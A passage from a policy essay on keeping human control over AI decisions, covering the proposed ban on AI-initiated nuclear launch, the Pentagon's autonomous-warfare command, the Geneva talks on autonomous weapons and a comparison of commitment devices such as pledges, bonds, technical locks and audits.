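The committee's draft would bar AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." The ban has no exception for systems that prove reliable, and it is not conditional on competition or the state of the technology. Members of both parties had proposed such a ban in 2023, and this time the Republican majority accepted it into the basic text of the bill.

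### The bill's fate and a new command

The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9 (Breaking Defense, 2026). On July 14, a motion to advance it in the full Senate failed because it won 50 votes to 46 but needed 60 (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212, mostly along party lines (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include robust limits.

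The Senate text had apparently not become law by early December. The bill would create a command for autonomous systems, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on December 2 the Pentagon was still waiting for Congress to authorize one. None of this suggests that senators objected to the nuclear ban, which was a small part of a bill authorizing more than a trillion dollars. A limit can fail to become law for reasons unrelated to its merits. If the ban had already been law, the same 60-vote hurdle would have protected it from repeal.

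Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for the Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30. The command would put the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters and begin operating by October 2027. Its mission, as described in a Pentagon memo of November 30, is building cheap unmanned systems in large numbers and "winning the cost exchange," which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary law, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary," according to the memo.

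An unmanned weapon can wait for a person's approval, so the command doesn't have to weaken the directive. But the command's success will depend on numbers and cost, and requiring a person to approve every strike limits how many weapons it can operate and how far it can cut costs. The memo also orders the services to set up career fields for robotics. Opponents of blinding lasers won their ban before armies had built budgets and careers around the weapon, and opponents of autonomous weapons are running out of time to do the same.

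### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which they banned blinding lasers in 1995. The latest round ended on November 21, 2026. The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

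The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of objecting, the chance of at least one objection would be 72 percent. In practice, the objections came from countries with a great deal to lose. Halfway through the conference, a campaign group counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States opposed a mandate to negotiate one (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Russia was among the countries slowing the talks, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

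Observers disagreed about how much the conference had achieved. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that works to uphold the laws of war, regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate." Switzerland's foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the meeting, called the result a significant step because governments would begin drafting an instrument. The new mandate does go somewhat further than the previous one, which covered only formulating elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature," according to UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office. The experts agreed on those elements on September 4, according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026). The new mandate still leaves open whether the instrument will be binding.

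Even a binding version might set a loose standard. The draft that diplomats discussed in March called for "context appropriate human judgment and control," according to Al-Monitor (2026). The word "appropriate" would again let each army decide how much human involvement a strike needs. A country could also withdraw from the convention on one year's notice, or at the end of the war if it is fighting when the year is up. That is slower than leaving the landmine treaty, but it still lets countries leave in peacetime, as five of Russia's neighbors did under that treaty.

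### Prohibitions, standards and the reasons for changing them

| Rule | Prohibition or standard | Who can change it | Stated reason for the latest change or proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Prohibition with wide exceptions | EU lawmakers; courts can reinterpret it | Legal certainty and competitiveness |
| Britain's version | Mostly permission with safeguards | Parliament; ministers can redefine a key term | Economic growth |
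| AI Act, Article 14 | Standard, plus a two-person check for identification | EU lawmakers | Late technical standards and costs |
| California's insurance law | Prohibition on denials by software | State lawmakers; Congress can override them | Protection of patients |
| Directive 3000.09 | Standard | The Pentagon or the president | Keeping pace with AI |
| Senate draft on nuclear launch | Prohibition | A later Congress, if it becomes law | Human control of nuclear weapons |
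| UN talks | No rule yet | Each party can block a text | Military powers want a freer hand, critics argue |

Competition, or a related aim such as growth or keeping pace, was a stated reason for most of the moves away from human decisions. Stated reasons are imperfect evidence, because a government may blame competition for a change it wanted anyway. Late technical standards would also have been a problem for the AI Act without any rival. Still, the pattern matches the theory. European data rules and weapons policy both apply where a government fears falling behind another, while California's insurers can't escape their rule by moving.

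Lawmakers can weaken a precise prohibition only by changing its wording, which makes the change easier to notice. Britain needed an act of Parliament to reverse its default, but the Pentagon could accept much less human judgment without rewording its current directive.

### Why the nuclear limit has wide support

Rival governments have agreed that a human must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France said so jointly in 2022, and Biden and Xi affirmed it in Lima in November 2024. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that President Trump and Xi had reached a broader understanding that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

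One reason for the support is that a country gains little by automating the launch decision. These decisions are so rare that requiring human approval is almost no burden in ordinary times. A country with missile submarines hidden at sea can also strike back after an attack, which makes a faster response less valuable. Leaders have a personal motive too, since few want to give their greatest power to a machine.

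The danger, by contrast, is enormous and shared by everyone involved. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. If a machine had acted on such a warning, the country that built it would have suffered along with its enemy.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons benefits a country by 1 unit a year because it could respond faster. Suppose also that automation raises the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war by one in 10,000, and that such a war would do the country 100,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 10 units a year, so automating leaves the country worse off by 9 units a year, whatever its rival does. This is therefore not a prisoner's dilemma, and each side has a reason to keep its own humans in charge without inspecting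 the other's command software.

An autonomous drone, by contrast, may win a battle this week, and if it hits the wrong vehicle, most of the harm falls on people in another country. Self-interest therefore supports the broader understanding that Bessent described much less than it supports the nuclear statement. A promise to "involve" humans is also easier to satisfy than a promise to leave them in control.

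The nuclear balance could change if a country's leaders feared that a first strike would kill them and destroy their weapons. A faster response might then be worth more than 10, and automation would start to look attractive. Soviet leaders had that fear in the 1980s. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet officials considered a fully automatic retaliation system and rejected it. The system they built, Perimeter, left the final step to officers in a protected bunker. The United States also responded in the 1950s by delegating the decision to other people, which the Senate's text would still permit.

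The agreement is also easier to reach because it covers so little. The Senate draft bars AI from the decision to launch but not from the work that leads up to it. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, but the committee left it out. A president with ten minutes to decide could therefore receive a warning an AI system had assessed and a list of targets it had chosen. The president's approval would satisfy the law even if the president had no time to question either.

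## Commitment devices compared: who can undo each, and at what cost

Legislation is one way to make a limit on AI autonomy last. A company can also make a public pledge, sign contracts, give outsiders some control or build the limit into its software. These devices differ in how they bind the company, who can undo them and at what cost, and how well they have worked so far.

### Public pledges

A company's leaders can withdraw a pledge whenever they like, and they lose by doing so only if customers, employees or investors care enough to act. Such pressure has a poor record of enforcing pledges. Firms that missed their emissions targets suffered no significant loss, and Google withdrew its pledge on weapons after less than seven years.

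Breaking a pledge can be expensive in the United States if it deceives customers, because the Federal Trade Commission can then act against the company. In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement. But a company that changes its pledge before changing its conduct faces much less legal risk. The threat of a deception case is therefore a stronger deterrent to secretly letting human approval lapse than to deleting the promise.

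### Duties to publish and justify changes

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to send the EU's AI Office each update to their frameworks.

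These rules hold a developer to its current framework but don't stop it from adopting a weaker one. The fines for violating the California law are also small for a company of Anthropic's size. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A duty to follow published promises may also lead developers to promise less.

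A justification explains why a developer changed its framework, but readers also need to know exactly what changed. Zhu argues that the law should require developers to list every change to a commitment. Companies have clearly described only about a third of their material changes, though they did better when they published more separate items. A marked-up copy shows every edit, but readers must work out which ones matter. In one small revision, Anthropic's marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while its written summaries clearly identified only three.

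Readers need the old versions too. Zhu found nine cases in which companies changed a file's text but kept the same web address or version label. Anthropic publishes a list of changes to its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document, but it has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so outsiders can't check the list. A duty to list changes would work better if companies also had to keep old versions online.

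Even with a complete list, people would only learn that a limit had been removed, and they would still need some way to respond, such as switching suppliers. California's legislature can also repeal its law, and Congress can override it. The law took effect only in January 2026, so its record is short.

### Contracts and money bonds

A contract lets the customer sue if the company breaks its promise. But the two can agree to drop the limit at any time, so the contract protects it only while the customer wants it. The Pentagon, for example, wanted Anthropic's limits removed. A hospital may value human approval at first and later give it up for a discount.

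Rules about human approval are hard to enforce by contract, because a company that breaks a contract usually has to pay only for the harm it caused. Skipping a review does no harm on most days, so the hospital may have no loss to claim until a wrong deletion goes through. The contract could set a payment in advance, but American courts generally enforce such a sum only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, and refuse if its purpose is to punish.

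With a money bond, a company hands over money in advance and loses it if it breaks its promise. American coal companies have to post bonds before they mine, so that regulators can pay to restore the land if the companies don't. Some states let large companies "self-bond", which means relying on their own financial strength instead of setting money aside. Three of those companies, Alpha, Arch and Peabody, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with self-bonds outstanding. A bond is therefore much safer if someone else holds the money.

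Bonds can change behavior, at least among individuals. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers in the Philippines an account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test after six months. Smokers who were offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than those who were not, though only 11 percent accepted the offer. AI companies may be just as reluctant to post bonds, especially those most likely to break their promises.

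### Who controls the company

A company can also change who has the power to drop a promise. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes two such arrangements. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters.

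Public shareholders therefore can't force Anthropic to drop a costly limit, but this protects the limit only if the people in control want to keep it. Anthropic had no public shareholders in February 2026, when its leaders withdrew its promise to pause. The founders can also change their minds without losing power, because their special share has no economic rights. They could give away 98 percent of their stock and still have a say in how it votes, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

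The special share protects the founders from shareholders only while most of them agree on how to vote it. Otherwise it follows the split among public shareholders, so a dispute among the founders about safety could leave the decision to investors. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's power to elect directors has no end date, but Mowshowitz writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

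That arrangement resembles Lohmann's central bank, whose decisions the government can override at a cost. It works only if the appointee cares more about the goal than the government does. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust meets this condition, because it looks to him like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its four current members include a former head of the Federal Reserve and the head of a national security think tank.

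OpenAI's history shows that formal control can fail in a crisis. Its nonprofit board fired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave. He was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had fired him left the board.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its business. It dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities. Under the restructuring that October, the nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and one of its committees could stop the release of a model. But OpenAI ended its 2019 cap on investors' profits. The attorneys general could bargain over the nonprofit's control because they were outsiders whose objection could have blocked the deal. As far as Mowshowitz's account shows, Anthropic's founders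 and employees don't need a comparable outsider's consent to overrule the trust.

### Technical locks

A technical lock makes an action impossible for anyone without the key. For example, a hospital can give an AI agent an account that lacks permission to delete backups. The agent can't get around the restriction by persuading a tired reviewer, but an administrator can grant the permission in seconds. The lock therefore constrains the agent much more than it constrains the hospital, just as the coded locks on nuclear weapons never restrained the president.

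Some locks also bind their owner. Amazon's cloud storage service has a setting that stops every user, including the account's owner, from deleting a file before a chosen date. The owner can still destroy the file by closing the whole account, but that is drastic and conspicuous. This kind of lock suits backups because they only need to be preserved. A lock would be harder to build for a decision that depends on context, such as whether to change a patient's medication.

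A company can also divide a key among several people. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to split a key into, for example, five pieces so that any three can open the lock but any two reveal nothing about the key. Suppose each holder independently has a 20 percent chance of wrongly giving in to pressure. The chance that at least three give in is then about 6 percent, compared with 20 percent for a single holder. Dividing the key also helps in a real emergency. If each holder has a 10 percent chance of being unreachable, the lock stays shut less than 1 percent of the time. These gains shrink if all five work for the same boss, so some of them should be outsiders.

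Locks are hard to undo, but a rule requiring them is as easy to change as any other rule. From 1997, US securities regulators required brokers who kept electronic records to use storage that nobody could overwrite. In 2022 the regulators added an alternative that industry groups had requested, which lets brokers change records as long as the system logs the changes.

### Outside audits and verification

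An audit makes it easier to detect when a company breaks its promise, though it doesn't stop the company from doing so. This strengthens the other devices, since penalties and conditional commitments deter cheating only if the chance of detection is high enough.

PYMNTS reported that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has completed more than 40 evaluations of advanced AI systems, some of them unreleased. But tests of what a model can do don't show whether a company's reviewers read what they approve. Auditors need to see the company's daily work to check that.

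Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's to check whether the company follows its safety commitments. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic made this commitment voluntarily and can withdraw it unless a law requires the access, though withdrawing it would be conspicuous.

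Who chooses and pays an auditor can affect what the auditor reports. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor. In the experimental group, auditors were assigned at random and paid from a common fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. An AI company that chooses its own auditor may get a favorable report even if the auditor is legally independent.

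### Agreements among rivals

If rivals agree to keep the same limit, none gains an advantage by dropping it. But any member can usually leave, and the main penalty is that the others may leave too. The chemical industry's early safety program shows how little such an agreement may achieve without inspections or penalties.

American antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that defense because competitors may not justify an agreement on the ground that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous might face the same objection. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support.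 The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division has warned against unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*.

A shared safety standard is easier to defend under antitrust law. Gan notes that under Justice Department guidance, officials weigh the benefits and harms of joint work on standards instead of treating it as automatically illegal. A standard requiring human approval before an agent destroys medical records would restrict one dangerous product feature without fixing prices or output. Companies could reduce the remaining legal risk by asking for an exemption. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes legislation and regulatory guidance.

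### What the White House accord requires

The most prominent agreement among AI companies so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that President Trump and six executives signed on September 29, 2026. The executives represented Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text.

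Each company committed to four layers of checks:

- internal controls that monitor its models for dangerous abilities and keep them from accessing computer systems in unintended ways
- an internal team to make sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. None of the four layers requires a person to approve an AI system's actions, so a company could comply with all four and still let its agents take high-stakes actions on their own.

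The accord has no enforcement mechanism outside the companies. As Gan points out, it sets no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish audit results. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. If a company ignored the accord, its own board committee would be responsible for fixing the problem. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that the companies can still decide the scope of their own oversight.

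The accord is a joint public pledge to arrange audits. The signatories left open turning these steps into law later, according to webindia123. A law could add penalties and set standards for choosing auditors. After two months, there is too little evidence to judge whether the companies are keeping the pledge.

### A package for one rule

No single device protects a limit against every kind of failure, but a company can combine several. In an invented example, a company earns $100 million a year from AI agents that manage records for 100 hospitals. It wants to promise that the agents will make no irreversible deletion without a person's approval.

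The firm first needs a narrow rule, which could be that no agent may destroy or overwrite the last recoverable copy of a patient's record without human approval. A copy counts as recoverable if the hospital can restore it within a day from storage the agent can't reach. Suppose the agents make 1,000 deletions a day at each hospital, but only three fall under the rule. If each takes ten minutes to review at $100 an hour, the firm spends about $1.8 million a year. Reviewing every deletion would cost about $600 million, six times the product's revenue.

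The narrow definition keeps the rule practical and gives reviewers time to think. It doesn't cover other kinds of harm, such as an agent entering the wrong blood type. The firm could evade the rule by labeling a poor backup "recoverable," so an auditor should regularly try to restore some records.

The firm could also tie the penalty to revenue. It could deposit 10 percent of the product's yearly revenue with a third party and lose the deposit if it stopped reviewing. If it had a one-in-four chance of getting caught, its expected loss would be $2.5 million, more than the $1.8 million it would save. Unlike a fixed penalty, the deposit would double if the business and its review costs doubled.

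Even the growing penalty fails to deter cheating if review costs rise faster than revenue. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the firm would gain by cheating once review cost more than 2.5 percent of revenue. If better audits raised the chance to three in four, that threshold would rise to 7.5 percent. The firm could also agree to pay a multiple of whatever it saved by cheating, if that was more than the growing penalty. Courts may refuse to enforce a private penalty far above the hospitals' losses, so a law authorizing the penalty would make enforcement more likely.

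An outside judge would rule on exceptions, which would prevent the firm from stretching them to suit itself. If an agent acted alone during a cyberattack because no reviewer answered in time, the firm would report the case and pay a fee. If the judge found that there had been no real emergency, the firm would also lose its deposit. The hospitals could appoint the judge for a fixed term and pay the judge from a common fund, so that the firm couldn't replace a judge who ruled against it. The judge could still make mistakes, and would need records that the firm couldn't alter.

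Finally, the firm could end the rule openly, by giving two years' notice and sending every hospital a list of what would change. The deposit would stay in place until the last day of the notice period, and hospitals could use the time to rebuild their own checks or leave without a fee. This means the promise isn't permanent, but a firm with no lawful way out might be more tempted to keep the rule on paper and let the review become a formality.

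None of these four parts ensures that reviewers pay attention. To test whether they do, the auditor could plant dangerous requests among the real ones. Reviewers who miss 5 percent of dangerous requests would have less than a 5 percent chance of catching 59 in a row, so catching all 59 planted requests would be good evidence that they miss less than 5 percent. The test works only if reviewers can't recognize the planted requests. Each hospital could also hold one of two keys needed for a covered deletion, so that the firm couldn't drop human approval without the hospital's help.

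The firm and the hospitals could still agree to cancel the whole package, unless they also gave a patients' group the right to object. A rival that skipped review could charge slightly less, since it would save 1.8 percent of revenue. A government could also punish the firm for keeping its limit, as the Pentagon punished Anthropic.

The package would be much harder to use for weapons. An army is unlikely to let an outside judge read its combat records, and a government that posted a bond could pass a law to take the money back. The table compares the seven devices when a company uses each one on its own.

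| Device | How it binds | Who can undo it | Cost of undoing it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Reputation; deception law if conduct doesn't match | The company's leaders | Often little | Poor; Google and Anthropic withdrew major pledges |
| Duty to publish and justify changes | Fines for breaking the current framework | The company can change its framework; lawmakers can change the duty | An explanation and some criticism | Short; companies' accounts omit many changes |
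| Contract or bond | Damages or loss of a deposit | Both parties together; one party if it pays | The harm caused, or the deposit | Mixed; self-bonds exposed regulators to bankruptcies |
| Corporate control | Limits who can drop the promise | The people in control | Little if they agree | Mixed; OpenAI's board lost its fight with staff, but its nonprofit kept control |
| Technical lock | Makes the action impossible without a key | Whoever holds the keys | From a few seconds to closing an account | Strong against outsiders, weak against key holders |
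| Outside audit | Makes breaches easier to detect | The company, unless a law requires the audit | Suspicion, or a penalty if required by law | Good when the company doesn't choose or pay the auditor |
| Agreement among rivals | Removes the advantage of dropping the limit | Any member that leaves | Retaliation, if others notice | Weak without inspections; the White House accord is too new to judge |
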